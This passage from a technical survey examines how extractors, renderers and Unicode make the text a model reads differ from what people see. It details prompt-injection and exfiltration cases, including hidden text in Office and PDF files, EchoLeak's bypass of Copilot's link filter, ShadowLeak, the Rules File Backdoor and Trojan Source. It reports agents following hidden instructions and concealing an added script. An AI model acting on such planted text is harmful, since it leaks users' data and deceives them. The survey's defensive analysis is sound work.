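These percentages apply to Li's test set and are weak evidence of how often documents mislead users in practice. Li chose the scenarios because extractors handle them badly, and used only a few documents for each. Most systems either failed all ten trials of a scenario or passed all ten, so the 400 trials provide much less information than 400 different files would.

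Two larger studies had similar results. One of them, *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, built 210 files from real financial reports and ran 8,400 trials on four services that accept Office files through an API (an interface for other programs). Depending on the service, 48% to 76% of the answers stated the planted fact. The study also made a clean twin of each file, with the same visible content but no divergence. The planted fact never appeared in 840 runs on these twins.

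Liu and Ming tested seven commercial services that accept PDFs, also through their APIs. The most resistant, Gemini 3, exposed 12 of the 25 gaps, and the least resistant, GPT-5.4, exposed 21. A gap counted if it succeeded at least once in ten calls. This is a generous criterion, but about 95% of the gaps that counted succeeded at least eight times in ten. As a control, they removed the gap from every test file and left the visible text and the prompt unchanged. No service produced the false claim or answer in 1,260 runs, so the models were evidently not hallucinating these errors.

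### Why the route mattered more than the model

Products from the same company can behave very differently. In Li's trials, the attacks misled Claude's chat assistant 80% of the time and Claude Code 24% of the time. Among Google's products, they misled Gemini 100% of the time and Antigravity 22% of the time. Claude Code and Antigravity often unpacked the file and looked at its parts, so they could find a footer or apply a number format. Codex and Copilot CLI mostly relied on standard extraction, and the attacks misled them in more than 80% of trials.

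This comparison is weak evidence on its own. Li asked every chat assistant to summarise the file but gave each coding agent a task suited to the document, such as stating the total due on an invoice. The products may also have run different models.

Li's controlled experiment removes both problems by holding the model and the question fixed and varying only the text. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 each received either the ordinary extraction of a misleading file or the extraction of a clean version, in four scenarios with ten trials each. All three models gave the false answer every time they received the misleading text and the correct answer every time they received the clean text. No model questioned the inflated total. Claude Opus 5.5 checked it against the individual items, but the extractor had failed to scale those as well, so they added up to the inflated total.

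A model given only false text can be expected to give a false answer. The experiment also showed that even current models did not treat the extracted text as suspicious, so better reasoning alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

*Beyond the Editing Canvas* reports the reverse experiment, which varied the model and kept the route the same. Three Claude models of very different ability read Office files through the same published extraction software in Claude's chat application. All three were vulnerable to the same 16 of the 21 constructions. Liu and Ming found the same pattern for PDFs, where three Claude models had the same 15 gaps.

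Updating a document converter can matter as much as switching to a different one. One release of the converter pandoc missed a text box placed off the page, and a later release extracted it. A company could change what its model reads by updating a library, and tests of the model alone would not reveal the cause. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* suggests running a fixed set of test files after every upgrade to catch such changes.

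With agents, though, the route can depend partly on the model, because the model can decide how to read a file. Li also tested Notion, a document application that lets users choose the underlying model. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered from the extracted text and failed every trial. Grok 4.6 passed every trial because it also requested an image of the page.

### Reading the page as an image

Grok's success suggests fixing this by giving the model what the person sees. If an application turns every page into an image and gives the model only those images, text that never appears on the page cannot reach the model that way.

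Gemini's web chat apparently switched to extracted text for long documents, perhaps to save money, and didn't notify the user. In Liu and Ming's tests on one-page PDFs, it exposed none of the 25 gaps, while Gemini's API exposed 12. They then added harmless pages in front of the test page. The web chat still exposed no gaps at 40 and 80 pages, but it exposed 21 at 120 pages.

Many services supply both forms. According to *File inputs* in OpenAI's developer documentation, the API sends a model with vision both the text and the page images of a PDF. Anthropic describes the same arrangement for Claude. This preserves information that either form alone would lose, but it gives the model two documents and no rule for choosing between them when they conflict. When Liu and Ming tested both APIs in March 2026, they found 21 gaps with GPT-5.4 and 15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the APIs already sent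 both forms then, adding the images was not enough to prevent these gaps.

OpenAI's API extracts only text from Word and PowerPoint files. How a file is processed can also depend on where the user puts it. OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that a PDF in a prompt goes through a mixture of text retrieval and image processing, while a PDF among a project's files goes through text retrieval. Two colleagues could therefore ask the same question about the same PDF and have it processed differently.

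Giving the model images of the pages can also leave it reading something different from what a person sees. A vision model can misread small or faint text, and different rendering programs can lay out the same Office file differently. A spreadsheet with thousands of rows has no natural division into pages. Images are a strong remedy for short PDFs with a fixed layout, provided the application never falls back on text.

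### Filtering out hidden text

An approach that takes less computation is to look for text that a person could not have seen. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that first searches the extracted text for phrases resembling instructions to a model. It then renders the small region of the page containing each phrase, reads the image with OCR, and looks for words that are in the extracted text but not in the image. The method doesn't depend on how the words were hidden, and it worked on all 26 of Murray's synthetic examples.

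Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted by the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025. It flagged three, all false alarms. It also recognised the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents Murray had collected, mostly CVs and research papers. Checking a conference paper took about 68 seconds on a laptop.

The false-alarm rate is impressive, but the evidence about missed cases is weaker. Murray found many of the 113 documents by searching the web for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which are much the same phrases the tool looks for. The tool found no hidden prompts in the conference's accepted papers, although the organisers had reported some, so either the authors had removed them or the tool missed them. More fundamentally, the tool's first step looks for instructions, so it would never compare a false budget total with the page.

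Filters that look for particular hiding methods can also miss others. Liu and Ming tested OpenDataLoader, an extractor with built-in filters for hidden PDF text. It removed text in near-invisible sizes and on disabled layers but let most other methods through. Kimi's service generally suppressed whole hidden paragraphs but missed short hidden fragments inside a visible line. Neither filter can correct visible text in the wrong order or a font that maps to the wrong letters, because there is no hidden text to remove.

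*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 29,322 generated PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. Many of the harmless files were matched controls, made from the same original document as a file with an injection. PromptGuard, a classifier given only the extracted text, caught about a quarter of the injected files. A trained detector that combined the text with features of the file's structure missed two of 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones.

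Thienpreecha and Subramanian conclude that flattening a PDF into text before inspecting it discards useful evidence. This is plausible, but the comparison favors their detector because they trained it, unlike PromptGuard, on files from the same generator as the test files. Detectors that used only structure did much worse than the one that combined structure and text. Another model that used only text achieved a perfect score by picking up traces of the generator, so a synthetic benchmark can easily mislead. On one unfamiliar family of attacks, the combined detector ranked the injected file above its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

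Its 4% false-alarm rate would also be a burden in practice. If that rate held for Murray's 3,257 conference papers, somebody would have to examine about 130 false alarms.

Such alarms are hard to avoid because these constructions are common in ordinary files. Li examined 2,229 Office files from government collections and open-data sites. Of the spreadsheets, 7% had a number format that materially changed a value, and 6% had a hidden sheet. Of the Word documents, 7% had hidden text and 56% had footers. Of the presentations, 71% had speaker notes. A detector that flagged all of these constructions would flag most files.

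*Beyond the Editing Canvas* reports more hopeful results. In a sample of 4,263 files, 16 of its 21 constructions each appeared in fewer than 2% of the files in the relevant format, which would make them useful warning signs. The two studies used different collections and partly different constructions, but they disagree even about hidden sheets, which *Beyond the Editing Canvas* found to be rare. An organisation that wanted to use these warning signs would first have to measure how common the constructions are in its own files.

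Harmless PDFs can also trigger warnings. Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that checks a file for the structures behind their 25 gaps in under 0.3 seconds, while OCR takes more than 20. It gave a high-confidence warning about fonts for nearly 7% of 4,722 academic papers. The usual cause was LaTeX, typesetting software that often leaves out the table that maps codes to characters. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these warnings and found all of them harmless. They recommend using the scanner to select files for closer inspection and advise against blocking files based on its warnings alone.

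In earlier work on PDF fonts, Markwood and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the computation needed to check a document. They would run OCR on each distinct character in its fonts, perhaps 100 to 2,000 of them, instead of on the 50,000 to 75,000 characters on its pages. A mismatch between a glyph and its declared character then shows up once, in the font. This check wouldn't detect a reordered column or a hidden paragraph in a font whose glyphs all match their declared characters.

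### Rebuilding the human view

None of these filters gives the model a correct document. Li's own remedy, Prism, tries to do that for Office files. It relies on the fact that the file format's specification determines most of what a person sees. A program can therefore work out from the file, without rendering it, whether a row is hidden, whether a footer belongs to a page and how a number format displays a value.

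Prism's main component collects text from the relevant parts, removes what the default view hides, applies the display formats and writes out the rest in order. It produces 1,000 for the budget, restores the footer in the pump manual and discards hidden claims. It averages about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown, an ordinary extractor.

This step leaves open some questions that depend on layout. In Li's example, a document contains the sentence "the contract is valid" and a floating text box with the word "not". The position of the box determines whether a person reads that the contract is valid or invalid. For such cases, Prism renders the document with two programs, LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, and has a vision model read both images. If the two readings agree, Prism uses their order. Otherwise, it reports an ambiguity. This takes about 12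 seconds. Li estimates that 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and 99% of presentations need it.

Prism can replace an application's extractor, or it can check the extractor's output and report differences. Checking suits coding agents, which choose their own tools. However, Sassaman's objection to filters applies most directly to checking, since a checker is useful only if the text it extracts matches what the person saw.

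In Li's tests, Prism recovered the human view in all five attack scenarios and in 28 further documents. Three models answered correctly in all 84 trials that used Prism's output and incorrectly in all 84 that used ordinary extraction. Prism also found the right order on all 14 test slides that had one. As a checker, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%), but several of the five contained a real divergence, such as text outside the visible area of a slide.

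Li wrote the 28 extra documents for the mechanisms that Prism's main component handles, so they test its consistency more than its coverage. The harmless files came from a software project's test collection, which may not resemble the files on a company's shared drive. A more basic problem is that Li defines the human view by the application that displays the file. For most people this is Microsoft Office, but Prism follows the specification and renders with LibreOffice and Quick Look. Prism could give a wrong answer with high confidence where Office departs from the specification or lays out a slide differently from both programs.

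Several kinds of content lie outside its present coverage:

- Its main component does not yet read PowerPoint content, or charts and print headers in Excel.
- It does not handle older binary Office files, encrypted files or images.
- Text too small to see, or matching a background picture, may get through. In one test, half-point text evaded both the main component and a version of the rendering check that read text from a PDF instead of an image.
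- As a checker, it ignores changes in the order of whole lines, to avoid flagging ordinary slides, and so it would also pass a contract clause reversed in that way.
- Visible text might influence the vision model that reads the rendered pages.

PDF would need a different design from Li's method, which works where a specification fixes what the viewer displays and a program can compute it from the file. A PDF fixes the page's appearance precisely, but as shapes, and recovering letters from those shapes requires either OCR or the font tables that caused the mismatch. Liu and Ming propose comparing the page with the extracted text before the model receives either, and blocking unapproved differences. They leave open how a program should tell a legitimate difference, such as a picture's description for blind readers, from a harmful one.

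Removing everything outside the human view would also discard text that users may want an assistant to summarise, list or explain, such as speaker notes, a reviewer's comments or a hidden sheet of assumptions. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* suggests that extracted text should keep a record of its source and role, so that a model could distinguish the body of a document from a hidden row or a picture's description. Nobody has yet built and tested such a scheme for these attacks. It would require application developers to specify which view of a file counts as the evidence, a choice that most now leave to whichever extractor they install.

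## Why do web pages and Markdown resist a single reading?

A browser displays something for almost any text it receives as a web page, whereas Excel can reject a damaged workbook. In Markdown, the light notation that chat models use to format their answers, every text is a valid document. LangSec's rule to reject nonconforming input therefore excludes almost nothing in either format. Programs can still derive different structures from the same text, both when a model reads a page and when an application displays what the model wrote.

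### HTML specifies the repairs

HTML marks up text with tags, which open and close elements such as paragraphs, tables and bold passages. Web authors have always left out closing tags or put them in the wrong order. Up to HTML 4, the official syntax was based on SGML, an older markup standard with no rules for handling errors, and few if any browsers followed that syntax. According to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a Leanpub book on HTML parsing, most pages contained errors and depended on browsers to repair them.

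The current standard, *Parsing HTML documents* from the browser makers' standards group WHATWG, makes the repairs official by giving rules for building a tree from any document, correct or not. For example, the parser ignores a repeated attribute in a tag and moves stray text between a table's rows to just before the table. The algorithm has 84 states for splitting a page into tags and text and 21 modes for building the tree. The standard also lets a parser stop at the first error, but no browser does, according to Leanpub's *The HTML parser*.

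HTML's parsing rules are lenient but definite, a compromise that BGP's designers also reached for malformed routing messages. Two programs that follow the HTML rules build the same tree from the same broken page, but the algorithm is large. A simpler parser or an old library works on nearly every page but parses unusual ones differently from browsers. Scripts make agreement harder still because they can insert text into a page while the parser is reading it, so a program may have to run them to find out what the page contains.

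### Markdown has dialects

John Gruber released Markdown in 2004 as a written description and a Perl script that converts it to HTML. The description left many questions open, and the script was too buggy to settle them. *CommonMark Spec* (MacFarlane, 2024) lists 14 of these questions, such as how far to indent a list inside another list, and which address a link should use if the document defines it twice. Dozens of programs handled these cases differently. Users often didn't notice the differences at first, because Markdown never produces a syntax error.

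CommonMark is a specification meant to settle how Markdown should be parsed, with hundreds of examples that double as tests. It accepts any sequence of characters as a valid document. Unlike the HTML algorithm, it competes with other dialects. Many applications add tables, footnotes or rules of their own, and a Markdown file normally has no label for its dialect. Two programmers can each implement a clear specification carefully and still produce parsers that read the same file differently, because they chose different specifications.

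Every string is valid Markdown. A language that contains every string is regular, the simplest class of formal language, and a recogniser for it can accept any input without reading it. LangSec's limit on complexity therefore doesn't help with Markdown, because all the difficulty lies in choosing the parse tree.

Some Markdown text also disappears when a program renders it. A link's address can be defined elsewhere in the file, and the definition itself doesn't appear on the rendered page. Markdown allows raw HTML, including comments, which browsers don't display. Someone who reads a software project's instructions on a website sees the rendered page, while a coding agent that opens the same file reads the source.

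### How a web page reaches a model

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how to identify web agents, classifies them by how they read pages. Some use the HTML, some use screenshots, and others use the accessibility tree, a structure of headings, links, buttons and fields that browsers build for screen readers. Search assistants often use text from which an extractor has removed the tags and usually the menus and advertisements.

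| Form | What it keeps | How it differs from the human view |
|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | All the markup and text in the source | Includes comments and hidden text; lacks the layout and anything a script would add |
| Cleaned text | The main text, if the extractor finds it | Loses layout, often damages tables, and may include hidden text with no sign that it was hidden |
| Accessibility tree | The role and label of each element | Loses most of the layout; may include labels meant only for screen readers |
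| Screenshot | What the browser drew | Loses link addresses and anything outside the captured area |

*TimeWarp* (2026), which tests agents on past versions of websites, shows an early Wikipedia home page in three of these forms. The HTML wraps each link in tags and identifiers, the accessibility tree reduces the link to a role and a label, and only the screenshot shows where the link appears on the page.

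Accessibility trees are popular because they are short. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. But the tree may not show that one element covers another, so an agent may try to click a button behind an open dialog. Some software removes covered elements first. For example, the test system in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) drops everything that is covered, not displayed or off the screen. This brings the tree closer to what a person sees at that moment, though a person could also scroll down to see more.

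Extractors that produce cleaned text mostly agree about news articles but disagree more about other kinds of page. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) tested 13 of them on 1,497 pages and scored the overlap between their output and a reference text from 0 to 1. Six leading systems scored 0.87 to 0.93 on articles, but 0.52 to 0.79 on forums and 0.46 to 0.67 on product pages. Some extractors discard forum posts because the markup labels them as comments, which are usually clutter on a news site. Others return only one item from a list.

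As with Word files, extractors that let through less unwanted text tend to miss more of the text they should keep. In Foley's tests, Goose3 let through 2% of the unwanted snippets and found half of the required ones, while Resiliparse let through 23% and found about three quarters. Foley developed the system that scored highest overall. The reference texts also leave out menus and sidebars, which people can see, so the scores measure how well an extractor finds the main content, not how closely its output matches what people see.

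The choice of extractor also affects which pages a model learns from. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three popular extractors over the same web archive and applied the same quality filters to the results, as developers do when they prepare training data. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filters did so with more than one extractor. One extractor generally removed tables, another sometimes merged their columns, and the third sometimes lost the contents of cells.

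### What search tools leave out

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested the web-fetching tools that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offer through their APIs. Between September and November 2026, they put unguessable codes in pages on their own servers and asked each service to report them. All three services found the codes in ordinary HTML. None reported codes that only a script would have added to the page, so the model's copy can lack text that a person would see in a browser. All three also missed codes in the structured data that many sites include for search engines, although those codes were readable text in the HTML.

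xAI's tool read only the first half megabyte of a page and did not tell the user that it had stopped. OpenAI's tool was selective in another way. The researchers served the same 2 KB of text under five different labels for its format. Anthropic and xAI read it every time, while OpenAI read it as HTML or plain text but refused it as Markdown, XML or CSV. A label that readers never see thus determined whether the model received the page. The refusal does at least produce an error, which is closer to LangSec's advice than silently dropping the end of a document.

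The services also reuse stored copies of pages. On one set of public pages with numbers that only increase, OpenAI's answers were typically about an hour out of date, xAI's about eight hours, and Anthropic's about eleven. A person and a model can therefore get different text from the same address even if their parsers agree.

A site can also deliberately send different pages to browsers and AI agents. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) fetched pages from 4,705 popular sites, changing only whether the request identified itself as coming from Chrome or from an AI agent. When they used the name of ChatGPT's fetcher, 74% of sites sent the same page they sent to Chrome, 5% sent a different page and 21% refused the request. Real agents are probably refused less often, because sites distrust requests that use an agent's name but come from an unknown address. Anthropic's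 real fetcher received 77% of the pages that the researchers were refused when they used its name.

The 5% mostly reflects how sites treat bots in general, since an invented bot with no connection to AI received different pages on 2.9% of sites. Even for a human visitor, a page can change from one visit to the next. Chen, Chen and Karray had to allow for this, because a simple comparison would have flagged 7.2% of sites by chance.

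Text sent only to agents was rare. Four sites sent AI systems text written for them that browsers did not receive, and at one, a major news publisher, that text was a bank's advertising. Some sites send a Markdown version of a page to any client that asks for it, and this version differed from the browser's page on 6.2% of sites. Nineteen sites used the Markdown to address AI systems, and three of them tried to steer the model, for example by telling it how to describe the company.

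### Instructions that people do not see

Khodayari and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web archive for instructions to AI systems, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. They confirmed 15,387 instructions, about 87% of them invisible to people. Roughly half were in HTTP headers, the information a server sends before a page. Others were in comments, structured data, or text whose colour matched the background.

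Such instructions are still uncommon, appearing on about eight in every million pages in the web archive. The search used known English phrases, so it would have missed subtler wording. Many of the instructions were also defensive, such as requests not to train on a page or tests to expose automated visitors.

Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 distinct instructions and measured their effect by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, for 5,200 runs.

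| Form of the page | Runs in which the model followed the instruction | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text with the tags removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structural snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Most of the failures happened because the page was too long for the model. Excluding them would raise the figure for HTML only to about 1.4%, so length does not explain the difference. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that markup helps a model notice that an instruction was hidden, and that removing the tags makes the instruction look like ordinary text. The true gap may be larger than the table shows, because only the raw response includes headers, and any instructions placed there could not have reached the model as plain text.

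These results give some support to the proposal, made for Office files, that extracted text should keep a record of where it came from. But they come from a single task without tools, so they provide little evidence about how often a working agent would take a harmful action. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

Adding a screenshot may do little to protect a model from planted instructions if it still receives the page's text. In a small experiment in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), planted instructions succeeded in 9 of 104 runs when Gemini 2.5 Flash received only the accessibility tree, and in 11 of 105 when it also received a screenshot. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

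Another approach is to remove hidden text before the model reads it. A browser computes how each element is displayed, and software can use that information to find the hidden text. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a browser-based defence that does this, though its prototype mainly targets transparent and very small text. Murray's comparison of text with its image also applies to HTML, but it needs OCR. Both approaches require rendering the page, which takes longer than simply fetching it. Chen, Chen and Karray suggest that answer engines should also fetch each page as an ordinary browser would and flag any text found only in the agent's copy. This would increase traffic to websites, many of whose operators already object to automated visits.

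### When a sanitiser and a browser disagree

Web developers faced the same problem long before language models. A site has to remove any scripts from users' comments before displaying them, or an attacker's code could run in other visitors' browsers. A program called a sanitiser parses the comment, deletes whatever looks dangerous and writes out the rest as HTML. The visitor's browser then parses that HTML again.

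*Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (Klein and Johns, 2024) tested 11 HTML sanitisers, written in five programming languages, on generated fragments of HTML that are difficult to parse. Every sanitiser misread some fragments and removed harmless content as a result. The researchers' software also automatically found ways past all but two of the sanitisers. Sometimes a sanitiser misread harmless markup and wrote it out in a form that a browser would treat as an attack.

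Programs read the same web page differently partly because some rely on old parsing libraries. *Opinions are like bugs* (tehryanx, 2023) traces a flaw in the sanitiser Loofah to a library whose rules for comments dated from 2000, when the standard gave no clear guidance on badly closed ones. *Sanitize Client Side*, by the code-security company Sonar, reports a similar pattern in PHP, where one set of bypasses worked against most sanitisers because of how they parsed HTML. In the note-taking application Joplin, a disagreement between parsers let an attacker run commands on the user's computer.

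Sonar recommends sanitising HTML in the visitor's browser, in the context where it will appear, and never editing the result afterwards. This applies LangSec's rule about shared parsers to HTML. The advice also suits chat applications, because many of them convert a model's Markdown to HTML, sanitise it and pass it to a browser. Each conversion adds another parser that may interpret the text differently from the previous one.

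### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak confidential data by sending an employee an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how several safeguards failed in turn. An attacker's email to an employee contained instructions for Copilot, phrased as ordinary business text so that Microsoft's detector would not recognise them. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the email, it could write confidential data into a web address in its answer. Any request to that address would deliver the data to the attacker.

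Microsoft had anticipated this and used a filter to remove external links from Copilot's answers. Markdown lets a writer put a link's address either beside its text or in a separate definition. The filter recognised only the first form, but the program that displayed the answer recognised both. A simple filter makes this mistake because, under CommonMark's design, a program cannot tell whether a bracketed phrase is a link until it has read the whole document and collected the definitions.

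A link leaks data only when somebody clicks it, but applications load images automatically. Markdown images can also keep their addresses in a separate definition. The browser was supposed to load images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request, so it could have passed the data on without the employee clicking anything.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement, and reported no known attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now strips external content of embedded images and links with separate definitions before the model reads it. Removing these forms closes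 the known gap, but the filter and the display may still interpret other syntax differently.

Besides the parser differential, EchoLeak required a detector that missed the instructions, images that loaded automatically, and an approved service that relayed requests. Fixing any one of these would have prevented the version that required no click.

### What the remedies cost

A restricted subset of Markdown comes closest to what LangSec prescribes. Developers decide which features an answer needs, perhaps paragraphs, lists and tables, and write a grammar for those alone. The application can then reject anything outside the grammar and show it as plain characters. The drawback is that users lose the excluded features. *Trust No AI* (2024), a survey of prompt injection, reports that Amazon stopped data leaks from its assistant Q for Business by no longer rendering links. In a search assistant,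 the same measure would remove the clickable sources that let readers check its answers.

An application can also parse the answer once, keep only approved elements and build the display from the resulting tree. A link that the parser failed to recognise would then appear as harmless text. This works best if the display code uses the tree directly. Many applications write the tree out as HTML instead, and WHATWG warns that a browser may not recover the same tree from it. In one of its examples, a field in a nested form ends up belonging to the outer form. Writing out only a few simple elements avoids most of these cases. Developers still have to supply the same display code everywhere answers appear, such as a website, an email program and a phone.

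Filtering with the renderer's own parser keeps all of Markdown and would have caught EchoLeak's links. But the filter has to change whenever the renderer does, and an assistant with several renderers needs several filters. Dejector had the same drawback because it worked only with one exact revision of a database's parser. Chat applications also display an answer while the model is still writing it, and a definition in the last line can turn an earlier phrase into a link. The filter must therefore either recheck the whole answer after each addition or hold it back until it is complete.

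Blocking external loads works even when parsers disagree about Markdown. A site's Content Security Policy lists the domains from which its pages may load images and other material, and the browser checks each request against that list, regardless of the markup that caused it. For an assistant with access to confidential data, this is the most dependable of the four remedies, provided that no approved service relays requests elsewhere. Developers have to examine every domain they approve, and users lose images from all the others. *Context-Auditor* (2022) reported that most web applications did not deploy such policies properly. A policy on images also doesn't block links that a person might click, so an assistant that displays links still needs a reliable filter.

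None of these measures covers requests that an agent makes itself. In ShadowLeak, a flaw that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, an email with visually hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send data from a user's inbox to an attacker's address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it did not depend on how the user's browser displayed the answer. Preventing such attacks requires limits on what an agent may do after reading untrusted text.

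## When do people, filters and models read the same characters differently?

A person and a model can read different words in the same plain text, even though it has no hidden rows, style sheets or scripts. Programs store text as numbers, and a person sees only the shapes that a screen draws for those numbers.

### From numbers to shapes

Unicode, the standard behind nearly all modern text, assigns each character a number, its code point. An encoding specifies how to write code points as bytes. The most common encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for unaccented English letters, digits and ordinary punctuation, and two to four bytes for everything else. A font supplies the glyph shown on the screen. Different code points can have identical glyphs, and some have no glyph.

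The letter "é" can cause trouble because Unicode can encode it in two ways, either as a single code point or as "e" followed by an accent that attaches to the letter before it.

| Version | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| One code point | U+00E9 | C3 A9 |
| A plain e followed by an accent | U+0065, U+0301 | 65 CC 81 |

The two ways of encoding "é" should look the same on screen, but they differ from the first byte. A program that compares bytes will therefore treat two copies of "café" as different words if they use different encodings. If a firm's list of approved suppliers used one encoding and an invoice used the other, a payment guard that compares bytes would reject a genuine supplier. With a list of banned suppliers, the same mismatch would let a banned supplier through.

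Normalisation remedies this by converting text to an agreed form before any comparison. The Unicode Consortium requires programs to treat the two versions of "é" as equal and defines two such forms. NFC combines letters with their accents where it can, and NFD separates them. After either conversion, equivalent strings have identical bytes, so each form is a canonical form in the LangSec sense.

Two other forms, NFKC and NFKD, also replace variants such as superscript digits and extra-wide letters with the ordinary characters. For example, NFKC would turn 10² into 102. The Consortium warns that this loses information and recommends it mainly for identifiers, such as usernames.

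Programs that normalise differently can disagree about a harmless file. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (UTS 55; Leroy and Davis, 2024) gives the example of a French program with two counters, both named "lignes_imprimées" (lines printed) but with "é" written using different code points. A compiler that doesn't normalise names keeps the counters separate, and the program works. If the compiler does normalise them, the names collide, and the program reports a total of zero lines and doubles the count for each document.

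### Kinds of disagreement

Four kinds of character account for most of the disagreements between people and programs.

| Kind | What a person sees | What a program receives |
|---|---|---|
| Characters with no visible form | Nothing | Extra code points |
| Direction controls | Text in display order | Text in stored order |
| Look-alike letters | The same letter | Different code points, such as Latin a and Cyrillic а |
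| Compatibility forms | A styled or resized letter or digit | A separate code point, which NFKC replaces with the ordinary one |

Whether a character is invisible depends partly on the software that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and found 130 that had no visible effect in any of the three. The paper warns that some of these might show up in other programs. Its list also omits some invisible characters, such as those that select a variant of a symbol, because Unicode puts them in other categories.

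Unicode also publishes a list of look-alike characters, which has 6,565 entries according to paultendo's *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*. To compare two names, a program replaces each character with a standard look-alike and checks whether the results match.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, drew attention to look-alike characters in May 2025. *New attack scam on GitHub and Co*, from heise online, describes his example, in which a contributor replaces one letter of a web address in the code with a look-alike. The address looks the same to reviewers, but the program would contact a different site. GitHub, the code-hosting site, had begun warning about hidden characters two weeks earlier, but those warnings didn't help because a look-alike letter is visible. An update to Stenberg's post, *Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025), reports that GitHub was working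 on a fix.

Programs can also differ on where a line ends. Leroy and Davis describe an editor that starts a new line at a character the compiler does not count as a line break. The compiler then reads a safety check that appears on its own line in the editor as part of the comment above it, so the check never runs.

### Trojan Source

English runs from left to right, and Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. Software stores all three in reading order and uses an algorithm to work out where each character goes on the screen. Writers can correct the algorithm with invisible characters that control direction. Compilers read the text in its stored order, regardless of the order shown on the screen.

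Boucher and Anderson (2023), in *Trojan Source*, showed that a compiler and a human reviewer could read different programs in the same file. Most programming languages allow any character inside comments and quoted strings, so direction controls, which change the order in which text is displayed, cause no error there. But they can change how the rest of the line looks, making code appear to be a comment or a comment appear to be code. In one example, a function seems to subtract money from an account but stops before the subtraction, because an instruction that ends the function looks like part of a comment. Boucher and Anderson produced working examples in 12 languages.

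Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson gave 19 software suppliers 99 days' notice before publishing the Trojan Source attack in 2021. Nine committed to a patch, but the suppliers disagreed about who should fix the problem. The Rust compiler now rejects unescaped text-direction control characters, and the C compiler GCC warns about their misuse. Java's maintainers considered it a problem for code editors to handle. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) announced a warning on affected files, which users could ignore if they had put the characters there on purpose.

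With GitHub's help, Boucher and Anderson also searched more than a billion code changes from 2021 for unclosed text-direction control characters. They found them in 7,444 changes, but 98.8% of these were false alarms, many probably caused by faulty developer tools. Some of the others used similar tricks to obscure code, though not always maliciously. The attack was evidently rare before its publication.

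*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents, which often ask a person to approve a command before they run it. The person is then the guard. If the command contains direction controls, the person may approve something other than what the screen shows, because the executor reads the characters in their stored order. The risk is plausible because Boucher and Anderson's examples include Bash, a language for such commands.

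### The Rules File Backdoor

Many coding assistants read a "rules file", which lists a project's conventions in ordinary prose. Developers share these files online and seldom inspect them closely. In *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, Karliner (2025) of Pillar Security described a rules file that looked harmless but contained further instructions in invisible characters, and called the attack the Rules File Backdoor.

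In the demonstration, a developer asked the assistant Cursor for a simple web page. Cursor followed the hidden instructions to add a script from an outside site and not mention it. SC Media reports that GitHub Copilot did the same. The instructions were also invisible on the GitHub page where reviewers approve changes. Von Hippel and Miyazono cited this hidden-character attack, although they mistook the rules files for MCP configuration.

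Cursor and GitHub both initially held users responsible, and Cursor still did after Karliner sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub replied that users must review what Copilot suggests. Review only partly addresses the problem, because the added script was visible in the finished page but nobody could have found its cause by reading the rules file.

In May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on files with hidden text, which it said could be interpreted differently from how it appears, "especially by AI" (GitHub, 2025). The warning appears on GitHub's website, so it doesn't protect a developer who gets a rules file from somewhere else.

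### Do models act on text that people cannot see?

Karliner showed that the attack could work but gave no success rate. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured how often five models followed invisible instructions. Each test paired a simple trivia question with a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Graves wrote the hidden text in two ways, varied how much information the model received about it, and tested the models with and without a tool for running Python code. The study included 8,308 graded answers. The table shows how often each model gave only the hidden answer.

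| Model | Without the code tool | With the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
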